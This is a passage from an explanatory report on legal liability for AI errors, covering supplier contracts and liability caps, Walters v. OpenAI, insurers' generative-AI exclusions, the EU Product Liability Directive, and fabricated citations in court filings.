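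Large suppliers often promise to indemnify business customers, which means covering certain claims against those customers. These promises typically concern copyright, so they would help if a published report copied someone's text but not if it gave the wrong refusal rate. If the agency's contract capped the supplier's liability at £120,000, that would cover six harmful letters at £20,000 each, and the audit suggested that about 300 go out each month. The agency could try to negotiate a higher cap, notice of model updates, and a refund if the error rate exceeds an agreed level. The refund term would resemble the one that helped the Australian government.

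People who have no contract with an AI supplier have found it difficult to sue over false statements in its outputs. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its outputs could be wrong. A warning to check outputs therefore helps a supplier defend itself against claims from third parties as well as from customers.

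Insurance may not cover the resulting liability. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, covering any actual or alleged use of AI, for its policies on directors' liability and professional errors. Careful checking makes a claim less likely, but it doesn't restore cover that a policy excludes. An organisation that has started drafting with AI since it last renewed its insurance should ask whether its policy still covers that work.

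The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives some injured people a direct claim against the manufacturer. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

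The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Suppose a defective AI scribe adds a dangerous dose to a patient's note, a doctor misses it, and the patient is harmed. The patient may have a claim against the manufacturer, and the doctor's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer also can't exclude that liability in its terms. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the agency's claimant can't use it to recover her lost benefit.

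### Errors that seldom reach a court

Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of AI error in court cases up to December 2025, followed by errors such as misrepresented precedents and false quotations. This is partly because Charlotin's list covers invented content and would not include a brief that left out an important case, but invented citations are also unusually easy to prove.

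In *Ayinde*, the barrister's claim that the council was required to provide housing was also wrong, and it was central to the case. If she had supported it with real but irrelevant cases, the council would probably have treated it as a bad argument, and she might never have faced a disciplinary hearing. Removing false citations doesn't necessarily correct the reasoning. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, described by Vaquill AI, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supported, and the court called this a coverup.

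An omission in a benefit letter is less likely to reach a court, because the claimant may never learn of it. Even if she does, a lawyer may cost more than she could recover, and if the organisation settles her complaint privately, there will be no judgment for others to read.

Faulty reasoning is harder to prove than a fabricated source, because competent people can disagree about what the evidence supports. A client may need an expert to show that a consultant's conclusion was careless and not just debatable, whereas anyone can see that a cited book does not exist. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few disputes over liability for AI have reached the courts, so there is little case law on either kind of error. This doesn't mean that the errors are rare. If the agency designed its checks around the reported cases, its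 officers would look up every regulation cited in a letter but might still leave out the appeal deadline.
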